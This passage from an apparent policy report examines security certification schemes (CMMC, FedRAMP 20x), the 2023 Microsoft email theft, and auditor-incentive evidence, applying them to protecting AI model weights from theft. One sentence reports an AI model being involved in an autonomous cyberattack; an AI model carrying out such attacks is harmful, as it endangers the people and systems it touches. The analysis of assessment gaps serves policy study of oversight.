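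Firms can also time their lapses around assessments. A contractor could switch off multifactor login a month after its assessment and restore it a month before the next one. The control would be off for 34 months out of 36, and the C3PAO would find it working. More honest firms do a milder version of this when they put off deleting old accounts and installing security updates until the weeks before an assessor arrives. Frequent checks shorten the time a firm can leave a control off or put off this maintenance.

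The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because a firm's own staff may notice a failure long before any formal check. If the official who signs CMMC's yearly affirmation has someone examine the controls first, the average delay in detecting a failure falls from 18 months to six.

For model weights, even a day and a half may be too long. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, a thief could copy two terabytes in about four and a half hours. A developer that checks its controls every three days might learn which one had failed, but it would need an alarm during the transfer to stop the copying.

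### How 20x works

The company in the traditional route example, which sells software for handling job applications, would start the 20x route by identifying the systems that FedRAMP will cover. It would then have to demonstrate 46 "key security indicators", which FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) sorts into ten groups, including access management, logging and recovery planning.

An indicator describes a result, such as having measures to ensure that each user or device "can only access the resources they need". That indicator corresponds to about 50 entries in NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue behind the traditional route. FedRAMP's guidance for companies, *Key Security Indicators*, is "intentionally vague" about how to achieve the results because cloud services differ so much.

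Next, the company automates its checks. For a Class C certification, roughly the old moderate level, FedRAMP requires at least two automated methods for each indicator. The hiring company might write one program that compares the accounts able to open applicants' files with a list of current recruiters. A second might try to open a file from an ordinary account and confirm that the system blocks it. If a recruiter moves to the marketing department and keeps the old access, the first program will catch it, but the second won't. Under the pilot rules, companies had to treat a failed check, or a breakdown in the checking process, as a vulnerability to track and address.

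The company submits the evidence in JSON, which other software can read directly, so an agency's software could flag a failed check without an employee searching through hundreds of pages. A "security decision record" replaces the traditional security plan because FedRAMP wants to know what the company did rather than what it planned to do. When the company applies, its evidence must come from checks it made on the service within the past seven days.

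Unlike on the traditional route, much of the 3PAO's work is then testing the company's own checks. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires it to verify that each safeguard is in place and works. It must examine the safeguard itself, including the underlying code where appropriate, and may not simply review documents or screenshots. At the hiring company, an assessor could read the program that compares accounts, give a test account access it shouldn't have, and see whether the program reports it. The pilot rules also required the 3PAO to find out whether the automated checks covered every system on the company's list.

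During the pilot, 3PAOs could not recommend for or against authorization. While assessing a company, they may advise it on improving its security, provided this doesn't compromise their objectivity. The company puts the 3PAO's findings in its own submission, and the 3PAO must confirm that the company hasn't altered their meaning. A 3PAO also has to assess every applicable FedRAMP rule, not only the indicators. There are hundreds of these rules, though FedRAMP expects most to take little time to assess.

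After certification, the company must report significant changes to its service. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts them by how much they alter the risk.

| Type of change | Example | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Installing an ordinary security update | No notice |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing |
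| Transformative | Starting to train an AI model on federal customer data | Give notice at least 30 business days before starting, again at least 10 before, and within 5 after finishing and after verifying the change |
| Change of certification class | Moving from Class B to Class C | Get a new assessment |

These notices are useful because failures often follow changes, and checks on a fixed schedule are not timed to a company's system changes. But the company itself decides which type of change each one is. It must keep records of that decision and show them to FedRAMP on request. In an emergency, it can make the change first and give notice later.

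### From pilots to the first certifications

The first pilot covered low-impact services. By September 2025 FedRAMP had received 26 submissions and granted 12 pilot authorizations. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* describes some submissions as extremely high quality and others as "terribly confusing", which it attributes to running an open pilot with few guardrails. Uneven quality is a predictable result of telling companies what to achieve and letting them decide how to prove it.

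The second pilot tested the moderate level from November 2025 to March 2026, starting late because of a government shutdown. FedRAMP received 14 qualifying submissions and granted the first pilot authorizations on March 6 (FedRAMP, 2026). These went to a data service, a training platform and a compliance tool, according to ExecutiveGov.

FedRAMP published permanent rules in June 2026. In August it opened applications for Classes A, B and C. Class A is the entry level, and FedRAMP makes the yearly outside assessment optional for it. Perplexity, an AI search company, received the first full Class C certification, which FedRAMP announced on November 2. At that point, Will reports, 20x also had seven Class A certifications, 12 pilot certifications in Class B and about 14 in Class C. Nearly 100 more products had begun the process.

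No service yet has a 20x certification in Class D, the successor to the high level. In October FedRAMP published proposed requirements for a Class D pilot. Companies with traditional certifications can keep them until at least the end of 2028.

The pilots showed that companies can produce automated evidence and that some of it is good. They did not measure whether companies on the 20x route suffer fewer break-ins than those on the traditional one.

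### The firm writes its own tests

Companies submit evidence frequently under 20x, but they still produce it themselves. Each company decides what to measure, writes and runs the programs that measure it, and submits the results. FedRAMP also encourages companies to compete for agencies' business by publishing better metrics than their rivals. This may lead them to measure more, but it also gives them a reason to pick flattering measurements.

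Even an honest company can mislead itself if both of its programs work from the same list of servers, because neither will examine a server that is missing from the list. One indicator requires automatic inventories for this reason, but an inventory program can miss servers too.

A dishonest company could edit its programs after the 3PAO leaves so that they always report success. The checks would still run every three days, but an outsider might not read the code again for a year. The average delay in detecting this kind of deception is therefore six months again, and longer if the company restores the original programs before the assessment.

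Continuous assessment also requires people to read the results. In the pilot version of FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring*, companies gave agencies a summary report every three months, whereas the traditional route called for monthly evidence. A company may therefore learn of a failure within days, while an agency that relies on the summary learns of it months later. Agencies can find out sooner from other sources, such as vulnerability reports, if they have staff to follow them. FedRAMP has little spare capacity. In 2025 its budget fell from $22 million to $11 million and its staff fell to 28, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025). More evidence would not have helped with the Microsoft product that Dudley and Burke investigated, which FedRAMP approved despite its reviewers' doubts.

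Automated checks are also much better at reading a computer's settings than at assessing people and buildings. A program can confirm in seconds that a server encrypts its disk, but it can't tell whether a guard lets strangers follow employees through a door or whether the company looked carefully into an administrator's background. None of the 46 indicators covers guarded premises, and none of the NIST controls listed beside them comes from the catalogue's physical protection family. Staff screening appears only among the controls related to access. These gaps matter less for a company that rents servers from a certified cloud provider, since an assessor should already have examined the provider's data centers. An AI developer that runs its own data centers would have no such assessment to rely on.

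A disloyal employee is harder still to detect. An engineer who needs the model weights for work and copies them for a foreign government may have exactly the access the rules allow, so every check of account settings will pass. Some indicators help a little, such as those on reviewing logs and disabling privileged accounts after suspicious activity. But they work only if the copying looks different from the engineer's ordinary work.

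### The case for tests without warning

An unannounced deep test would cover some of these gaps, and the firm couldn't prepare for it without knowing the date. Specialists would choose which systems to examine, try to break in, and see whether anyone noticed. They could also check the doors, question the staff, and look for servers that the firm's programs had missed.

Unannounced inspections take longer than scheduled ones to find accidental failures. If an inspector has a one-in-twelve chance of visiting in any given month, visits average one a year. By the delay formula, a control that fails at random will then stay broken for an average of 11.5 months before an inspector finds it, compared with six months if the visit falls on a fixed yearly date. But unannounced inspections are much better at finding what a firm would hide from a scheduled assessor. It makes sense to combine them with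 automated checks, which can find ordinary failures within days and leave inspectors free to examine people, buildings and the checks themselves.

Such tests would be expensive and could disrupt a service that millions of people use. The testers would also learn how to break into the firm, which would make them a target for the same spies. These are good reasons to keep the tests rare, and perhaps to use government staff or a very small number of vetted companies, but they don't justify telling the firm the date in advance.

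FedRAMP already runs one modest test of its own, emailing each provider's security contact every quarter to see whether anyone answers. FedRAMP (2026) reports that 652 services responded in July 2026 and ten did not. It placed those ten in remediation, pending the loss of their certification. The test is very easy to pass, and FedRAMP has announced some rounds in advance, but the evidence does not come from the providers' own reports.

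### AI services on the priority route

In August 2025 FedRAMP began giving priority to some AI services. GSA (2025) described the target as conversational AI for routine use by federal workers. FedRAMP (2025) required each prioritized service to have demand from at least five major agencies or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers, and to be ready for 20x authorization within two months. FedRAMP could assess these services directly instead of leaving the work to a 3PAO. The permanent rules keep this option for prioritized services but describe its use as "extremely rare".

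OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the priority list, and OpenAI planned to complete a low-level authorization for it by early November 2025. Three AI providers on the priority route completed low-level authorizations in January 2026, according to the online guide *FedRAMP 20x Implementation*. Will reports that by November 2026, ChatGPT had a pilot certification in Class C, Google's Gemini for Government had a pilot certification in Class B, Perplexity had a full Class C certification, and Anthropic had begun the process. But as of June, FedRAMP's published priority list named only ChatGPT Enterprise, so Gemini and Perplexity may have been certified through another route.

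These certifications do not necessarily show that the companies protect their model weights, because FedRAMP sets the assessment boundary around federal customer data. Its *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a company to include every system that is likely to handle that data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The 2025 pilot version left it to the company to determine the scope in line with that rule.

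A server that answers federal employees' questions handles their data, so it belongs inside the boundary, along with the copy of the weights it uses. The training cluster, the storage that holds the original weights, and a researcher's workstation that can reach those weights may never handle federal data, so a developer could argue that they are out of scope. This is an inference from the rule, and a developer may have drawn its boundary more broadly.

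An agency could reply that the training systems belong in scope because anyone who tampered with the weights during training could make the finished service mishandle federal data. This argument is reasonable for sabotage but much weaker for theft, because a spy who copies the weights from a research server leaves the agency's data untouched.

The priority criteria mention models in one respect, requiring that anything a model learns from training on a customer's data stay in that customer's environment unless the customer agrees otherwise. This requirement protects the agency's information, but not the much larger body of weights the developer trained for its own business.

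Under the 2026 rules, adding new models to an approved service also usually requires only a notice afterward. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available to the government through ChatGPT Enterprise, weeks after one of them was involved in an autonomous cyberattack. The notice rule is sensible if the purpose is to protect agencies' data, since the new model runs behind the same safeguards as the old one. But the rule doesn't account for a more capable model being more valuable to steal.

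A certification program for model weights could keep most of 20x's methods but change the scoping rule. The new rule could require the assessment boundary to include every system that stores, uses or can reach the weights, such as the training cluster, backups and researchers' workstations. Automated inventories could then help the developer track every copy of the weights.

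## The 2023 theft of government email from Microsoft's cloud

In May and June 2023, Chinese spies read the email of senior American officials through a cloud service that had held a FedRAMP authorization for more than eight years. The fullest account of the theft is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a panel of federal officials and private experts who investigated major cyber incidents. For this review, it spoke to 20 organizations, including Microsoft and FedRAMP.

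### A key to almost any mailbox

When someone signs in to their email, the provider issues a token, a digital pass that opens the mailbox without another password check. The provider signs the token with a secret code called a signing key, and its mail servers accept tokens that carry a valid signature. A thief who has the key can therefore forge a token for someone else's mailbox. US Senator Wyden (2023) pointed out in a letter to three federal agencies that a strong password and multifactor login don't protect the victim.

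Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government, had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts such as Hotmail. The key should not have worked on the accounts of companies and government agencies, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made it work there too. The group could therefore access essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service.

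The group chose its targets carefully. It opened mailboxes at 22 organizations, along with 503 related personal accounts. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Congressman Don Bacon and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, shortly before the secretary of state visited Beijing.

Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. But it was still replacing its consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them entirely that year after a major outage linked to the process. It had no system to warn staff about old keys, so this one still worked two years later.

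### A customer raises the alarm

The State Department noticed the theft before Microsoft did. Its security analysts had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that flagged unusual access to mailboxes. The alert had raised false alarms before, and this activity could have been normal, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft on June 16.

The alert relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive license. The Commerce Department didn't have that license and learned of the theft from Microsoft a week later. Microsoft initially told the department that the theft took place on June 21, but logs later showed that the intruders had first got in on June 6.

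Microsoft at first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or broken into users' devices, and it took ten days to discover that they were forging tokens. After Microsoft disabled the key, the group almost immediately began trying to trick users into giving up access, which suggests that the forged tokens had stopped working.

Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the group got the key. In September 2023 it said that the key had probably ended up in a file recording a system crash, and that the group could have reached the file through an engineer's account. Microsoft soon realized that it had no evidence of such a file. It told the Board so in November but did not correct its public statement until March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly. When the Board finished its report, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had stolen the key.

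The Board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Its reasons included the series of avoidable errors, Microsoft's failure to detect the theft itself, and the late correction. The Board also compared Microsoft with rivals such as Google, which recorded many of its credentials in a database when it issued them, so that a forged one would have no matching record. The Board recommended eight such safeguards, each already in use at one or more major cloud companies.

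The Board wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to oversee reform personally, and suggested they consider putting security ahead of new features. Board member Joyce (2024), giving an individual comment on the report in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, credited Microsoft with significant effort to replace outdated technology and improve its basic security.

### The authorization Microsoft held

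The intruders got into Microsoft's Government Community Cloud (GCC), according to ProPublica, which published Dudley and Burke's investigation. FedRAMP's *Microsoft 365 Government Community Cloud & Supporting Services* lists GCC as certified since November 20, 2014, at Class C, the old moderate level, with 97 agency authorizations. Birkholz and Kumar named Exchange Online among the government services when they announced Microsoft's authorization from the health department's inspector general.

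Microsoft's *Office 365 GCC* states that GCC supports FedRAMP accreditation "at a High Impact level", but in 2026 a separate FedRAMP listing still showed the application for that level as in process, with no authorizations. GCC is a different product from GCC High, which FedRAMP authorized in 2024 despite its reviewers' doubts.

### Would an assessor have found the failures?

Senator Wyden thought the flaws were obvious and Microsoft's internal and external audits should have caught them. He asked the Board to examine why the outside audits required by FedRAMP missed them. The Board's report does not directly answer that question or describe where the authorization boundary ran. The table gives a rough judgment based on the Board's findings.

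| Failure | Inside the authorization boundary? | Could an assessor have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| The old consumer key still worked | Doubtful, because it belonged to a separate consumer system | Easily, by asking for the age of every active key |
| Government mailboxes accepted the consumer key | Probably, because the flaw affected the mail service itself | With difficulty, because Microsoft did not know about the flaw |
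| No alarm sounded when forged tokens arrived | Probably | Yes, with a test token, but the standard may not have required an alarm |

The failure to retire the old key was the easiest one to find, but also the most likely to be out of scope. FedRAMP's current rule covers any system likely to affect the confidentiality of federal data. In hindsight, that included the consumer key system, because its key could open government mail. But someone unaware of the flaw would have had little reason to include a system built for Hotmail users. On FedRAMP's yearly schedule, about two assessments would have taken place between the key's intended retirement and the theft, and both could have missed the key even if the assessor was careful.

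An assessment limited to the government email service might also never have examined the laptop that Storm-0558 used to get into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021. The laptop belonged to an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought. Once inside the network, Storm-0558 looked for documents about how Microsoft verified users' identities. Microsoft suspects that this break-in led to the theft of the key, though it has no direct evidence.

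Even inside the boundary, the Board found, the government's compliance rules did not consistently require sound practices for managing keys or issuing tokens. Wyden cited federal guidelines that called for replacing keys more often. These claims can both be true, because an assessor may have no duty to check whether a company follows every federal guideline. An honest assessor could therefore have approved a service with serious weaknesses.

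A list of controls also covers safeguards one by one, while a capable attacker looks for the one secret that would bypass the rest. Google's investigators linked Storm-0558 to a 2009 campaign against Google and other companies. The Board found that Microsoft's main rivals had strengthened their identity systems in response to that campaign. It wanted every cloud company to design these systems around a realistic account of what its likely attackers would try. An assessor can judge such a design only by asking how a foreign intelligence service would get in, which is harder than checking that each control is in place.

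### What one breach can show

The theft shows that FedRAMP authorization doesn't guarantee security, but it doesn't show whether authorized services suffer more breaches than others. Suppose authorization halves an attack's chance of success, but spies attack authorized services four times as often because those services hold government mail. Authorized services would then suffer twice as many breaches, even though authorization made each one safer.

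The case allows a narrow comparison between Microsoft's authorized government services and its other versions. Microsoft reserved the government services for American public bodies and certain federally funded research centers, so the foreign organizations among the victims must have used other versions. The same key opened mailboxes in both. The authorization therefore made no visible difference to this attack, though it may have protected against others. The State Department caught the intruders because it had paid for better logs and had staff who read them.

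### Signing keys and model weights

A single theft of a signing key or a set of model weights can do enormous damage, however good the owner's other defenses are. But Microsoft could disable the key, which a developer can't do with stolen weights. Storm-0558 also had to send its forged tokens to Microsoft's servers, where they left traces that a customer could find, while a stolen copy of a model would leave the developer no such traces. A signing key is much easier to smuggle out than a set of weights, though, because it would fit in a short email.

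Microsoft lacked the records to work out how its key was stolen. The Board recommended that cloud companies log all access to their signing keys and keep the logs for as long as a key is in use, plus at least two years. An assessor could require similar records for model weights, showing who opened them, from which computer, and where any copies went. Deleting unneeded copies of the weights would be the closest equivalent to retiring an old key.

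### What became of the recommendations

The Board advised FedRAMP to re-examine older authorizations periodically, giving priority to widely used or especially sensitive services. It also recommended a group of technical advisers, special reviews in high-impact cases, and security logs at no extra charge to customers. It asked NIST to update its control catalogue to cover risks to cloud identity systems. It wanted CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to check every year which safeguards the major cloud companies used and publish the results, naming any company that refused to answer.

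FedRAMP can now conduct special reviews with its governing board's approval. In June 2026, it called the monthly vulnerability scans on its traditional route "insufficient" and made stricter rules mandatory from December 7, with a grace period until March 2027. But it set that deadline in response to a new CISA directive, not the Cyber Safety Review Board's report. Better vulnerability checks might not have found an old key in a consumer system outside the boundary.

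The Board cannot follow up on its advice because President Trump dismissed it, as Murray describes in *Trump has fired a major cyber security investigations body*. In *Quo iisti CSRB?*, Rosenzweig (2026) lamented the Board's absence after a series of technology outages that November and noted that CISA had been without a leader since January 2025.

### The review of GCC High

FedRAMP began reviewing GCC High in 2020, after the Justice Department had approved it. ProPublica reports that FedRAMP's reviewers asked for diagrams showing where the product encrypted data as it moved between servers and suggested that Microsoft begin with Exchange Online. After three years, 18 technical sessions and 480 hours of review, the reviewers still did not have the diagrams they wanted.

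The 2023 theft briefly strengthened FedRAMP's position. Chris DeRusha, the White House's chief information security officer and a member of the Board, asked for a briefing from Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's interim director. Conrad left the briefing believing the White House would support him in being firm with Microsoft. In October he ended the review and told the company to start over. But at a meeting in December, the Justice Department's chief information officer took Microsoft's side.

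A new director restarted the review in 2024. The new team reviewed only two of GCC High's many services, Exchange Online and Teams, and found fundamental problems with how Microsoft looked for and fixed vulnerabilities. FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway on December 26, 2024, with conditions and a warning to agencies about unknown risks. Its reviewers had written that a refusal would affect agencies already using the product. Defense contractors were using it too, because the Pentagon requires their cloud services to meet FedRAMP's standards, and some feared losing their contracts.

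Microsoft disputes the criticism. In *Built on Trust*, Lorimer (2026), a Microsoft vice president, called the reporting flawed and the technical review "comprehensive and exhaustive". Lorimer said the authorization included a plan for fixing the remaining problems, as is normal for FedRAMP. John Bergin, who represented Microsoft in the talks, told ProPublica that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams it requested, which would help excuse the delay. Former reviewers, however, said they had given Microsoft a template and that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail. Lorimer's reply does not address the reviewers' reported lack of confidence in the product.

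GSA did not answer ProPublica's written questions about GCC High. It said that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves. An authorization with a warning could be reasonable by that standard, but agencies often lack the staff to investigate such a warning, and the reviewers had complained that they did not have enough information themselves.

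A stricter review of encryption would not necessarily have prevented a theft like the one in 2023, since a forged token can open a mailbox however well the provider encrypts the mail in transit. The review more clearly shows that FedRAMP had little power to refuse a product once agencies and contractors depended on it. A certification program for AI developers would have the same problem if it assessed a developer's security only after the government relied on its models.

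## Assessors paid by the firms they assess

FedRAMP's reviewers found it hard to refuse Microsoft because agencies already depended on its product. C3PAOs and 3PAOs have a more direct reason to avoid a refusal, since the firm they assess chooses and pays them. Despite accreditation and CMMC's conflict-of-interest rules, a strict assessor could lose clients to a more lenient one, even if no client asks for leniency.

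The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment with factories in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to measure its air and water pollution in three seasons of the year and report to the state regulator. Safeguards required auditors to have technical qualifications, renew their certification every two years, and audit no plant more than three years in a row. Auditors could also lose their certification for an inaccurate report.

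Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At the lower price, many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the arrangement for two years. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

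- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

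Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors reported 7 percent of these plants as over the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59 percent were over it in the repeat readings. The auditors reported 73 percent of the plants as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, a range where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. Only 19 percent of the repeat readings fell in that range.

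Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid it, so better auditors do not explain the change.

The plants under the new system also began to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations below that of the other plants, mainly because their wastewater was cleaner. Part of this gap comes from a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings shrinks it to 0.11.

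The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. These plants were also the most likely to be punished if an audit was honest. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70 percent of the time when a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but less than 10 percent of the time when a plant was under one and a half times the limit. Accurate audits seem to have changed plants' behavior mostly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

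### Why no single part gets the credit

The experiment cannot show how much each part contributed, because plants under the new system got all of them together. The sample was too small to test the parts separately, and Duflo and colleagues argue that some would probably fail alone. Without repeat checks, an auditor could take the higher pay and still invent the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, those with a reputation for leniency would still get work, which would weaken the effect of repeat checks. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to cover the measurements.

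Some separate evidence supports the bonus. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling, but when the bonus began, it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the other plants. This suggests that auditors became more honest. However, every auditor in the new system became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so something else that changed at the start of the second year could have caused the jump. The bonus was also added on top of the other three parts, so a certification program that copied only the cheapest part would have no good reason to expect an 80 percent fall in false reports.

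### Seals that attracted the wrong websites

Weak checks can also affect which firms seek a certificate. In the 2000s, many websites displayed seals meant to assure visitors that the sites respected their privacy. TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, charged up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on websites' self-assessments. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared the seals on about half a million popular sites with data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested whether sites sent spam, offered spyware or had other bad practices. Edelman served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

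| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Edelman found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Sites with the seal were still more likely to be untrustworthy after he accounted for popularity and whether the sites were commercial.

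Economists call this adverse selection. A well-known, honest shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it. A site that plans to spam its visitors gains much more, so it has more reason to apply if the seal is easy to get. A seal should increase a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17 percent of trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38 percent of untrustworthy sites. A visitor who knew this should have trusted a site slightly less on seeing the seal.

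TRUSTe (2006) rejected this conclusion when an earlier version of the study appeared, saying that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. SiteAdvisor's tests also differed from TRUSTe's rules, which let a site send someone hundreds of emails a week and keep its seal. The study is therefore better evidence that the seal misled visitors than that TRUSTe misapplied its own rules. But TRUSTe's enforcement was weak. It had reportedly revoked only two certifications in ten years, and it concluded that none of 3,416 complaints required a member to change anything.

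BBBOnLine also charged the sites it certified, but it examined applicants more closely and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau. Its members did better than average, though 287 sites are too few to rule out chance. This suggests an assessor can charge the firms it certifies and still be fairly strict, but BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants and eventually closed the program to new ones.

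Adverse selection is less of a problem when certification is mandatory, because careful firms have to apply along with careless ones. But under CMMC, a firm with poor security could still look for the most lenient C3PAO. A voluntary certificate for AI developers could have both problems, attracting the developers that most need to reassure the public and letting them choose their assessors.

### The allegations against Delve

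In March 2026 an anonymous author accused Delve, a startup that helps companies obtain security attestations, of selling worthless ones. Delve's customers wanted documents such as SOC 2 reports, in which an independent auditor gives an opinion on a company's safeguards, or certificates under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the startup was valued at $300 million.

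DeepDelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that the company Delve produced fake evidence and wrote conclusions for auditors who approved them without proper checks. The post also claimed that Delve skipped major requirements while telling clients they were fully compliant. DeepDelver, by their own account in The American Bazaar, worked for a former client of Delve.

Delve denied the allegations. According to TechInformed, it said that it did not conduct audits, that independent licensed auditors issued the final reports, and that customers could bring their own auditor or use one from its network. It attributed similarities between clients' reports to standard templates. It also offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. Later it said the evidence pointed to "a malicious attack rather than a genuine whistleblower", according to TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup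 Delve*.

Several of Delve's customers were AI companies, though none was a leading model developer. One was LiteLLM, whose software millions of developers use to connect to AI models. Shortly after the accusations, attackers planted credential-stealing malware in LiteLLM's open-source code. TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* (2026) reported that LiteLLM's website was still advertising the SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications it had obtained through Delve. According to Digital Today, LiteLLM then dropped Delve and said it would be recertified through another company.

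TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* confirmed that Delve had also handled certifications for Context AI, a startup that trains AI agents. A security incident at Context AI led to a data breach at the web hosting company Vercel. Three other Delve customers, Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x, announced that they were moving to its rivals, according to *Inc.*

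Neither security incident proves the allegations, because an honestly certified company can also be hacked. Linking a break-in to a false attestation would require evidence that an auditor approved a missing or broken safeguard and that the attackers exploited that weakness.

Even on Delve's own account, an auditor that gets much of its work through Delve's network has a reason to please Delve as well as the client. CMMC's ban on consultants assessing their own clients would not, by itself, stop a consultant from sending all its clients to one friendly C3PAO. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may face the resulting liability themselves.

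### From smokestacks to servers

The Gujarat experiment worked because a second team could check the first team's measurements by returning to the same outlet about ten days later and taking another sample. Security assessors cannot check each other this way on the outcome that matters most, which is whether an intruder has got in. Two assessors who find no intruder may both have missed the same one, and if only the second finds an intruder, the break-in may have happened after the first assessor left.

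But a second assessor can recheck many safeguards. A server's disk encryption is either on or off, and the system's logs may show whether someone changed the setting between the two visits. A program could score assessors by how many requirements they marked as met that a second assessor found unmet. The score would have to leave out questions on which two honest assessors could disagree, such as whether a firm has analyzed its risks well enough.

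Such a score would measure whether the assessor did the work, which doesn't establish that the firm was secure. A bonus based on it could do harm if assessors focused on settings that were easy to recheck and spent less time looking for unusual ways to reach the model weights.

A program could also test assessors by planting a flaw. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an inspector's employer changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. For example, the Pentagon could build a mock contractor's network with known weaknesses and have C3PAOs assess it without telling them it was a test. This would reveal incompetence as well as dishonesty, but a convincing fake company would be expensive to build, and assessors might soon learn to recognize it.

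The improvement might also be smaller than in Gujarat, where false reporting was widespread. C3PAOs' work already gets an outside quality review, so they may make fewer false reports. Their scores alone would not show whether they do. A cluster of CMMC scores just above the passing mark of 88 could be a sign of false reporting, like the cluster of Gujarat pollution readings just below the legal limit, but it could also come from honest firms that stopped improving once they reached 88. In Gujarat, it took repeat readings to rule out the innocent explanation.

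### What the remedies would cost

The first four remedies in the table come from the Gujarat experiment. Edelman suggested the last two for privacy seals. The dollar figures are rough estimates based on the $31,000 that the Pentagon expects a small contractor to pay a C3PAO.

| Remedy | How it could work for security assessors | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The program picks a qualified assessor with no ties to the firm | Little money, but firms can't shop for a better price or a specialist |
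| Fixed fee from a central pool | Firms pay the program, which pays assessors by the size of the assessment scope | Administration, plus up to $27,000 per assessment if fees had to rise as much as in Gujarat |
| Repeat checks | A second team reassesses 20 percent of firms without warning | About $6,200 per certified firm, or less if the team checks only some requirements |
| Bonus for accuracy | Pay depends on agreement with the repeat checks | Nothing extra on average, but it requires repeat checks |
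| Liability for careless certification | Those harmed can sue a negligent assessor | Insurance and legal fees, and perhaps fewer assessors |
| Published complaints | The program publishes complaints about certified firms and what came of them | Little money, but details could help attackers |

The fee increase is probably too high, because Gujarat's old fees did not cover the work and C3PAOs' fees may already cover it. Fully repeating a fifth of CMMC's assessments would also take about 230 lead assessors, on top of the roughly 1,170 the program would need anyway.

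The penalty for leniency also has to be large, because most lenient assessments would not be rechecked. Suppose a C3PAO could earn an extra $31,000 by passing a firm that should fail. If the program rechecks 20 percent of firms and a recheck exposes leniency 80 percent of the time, the C3PAO has a 16 percent chance of getting caught. The penalty would have to exceed $31,000 ÷ 0.16, or about $194,000, to make leniency unprofitable. Refunding the fee would be far too small a penalty, but losing the right to assess could be enough to deter a busy C3PAO.

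Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that their reforms cost about $1,300 per plant, including some of the pollution-control equipment that plants installed, and produced $7,300 in benefits. A similar calculation for security would require estimating how many thefts better assessments prevent and how much damage each theft would have done. Both are much harder to measure than pollution.

Some of these remedies would work differently for AI developers. With only five developers, rechecking 20 percent would mean one repeat assessment per round, which is too few to judge the assessors. Rechecking every developer would make more sense, and the developers could easily afford it. Randomly assigned assessors might also need to stay with a developer for several years, because they would need time to learn its unusual systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial auditors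 for the same reason. But longer assignments would also give the assessor and the developer more time to become friendly, which makes the repeat assessments more important.

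## RAND's security levels and the SL5 standard

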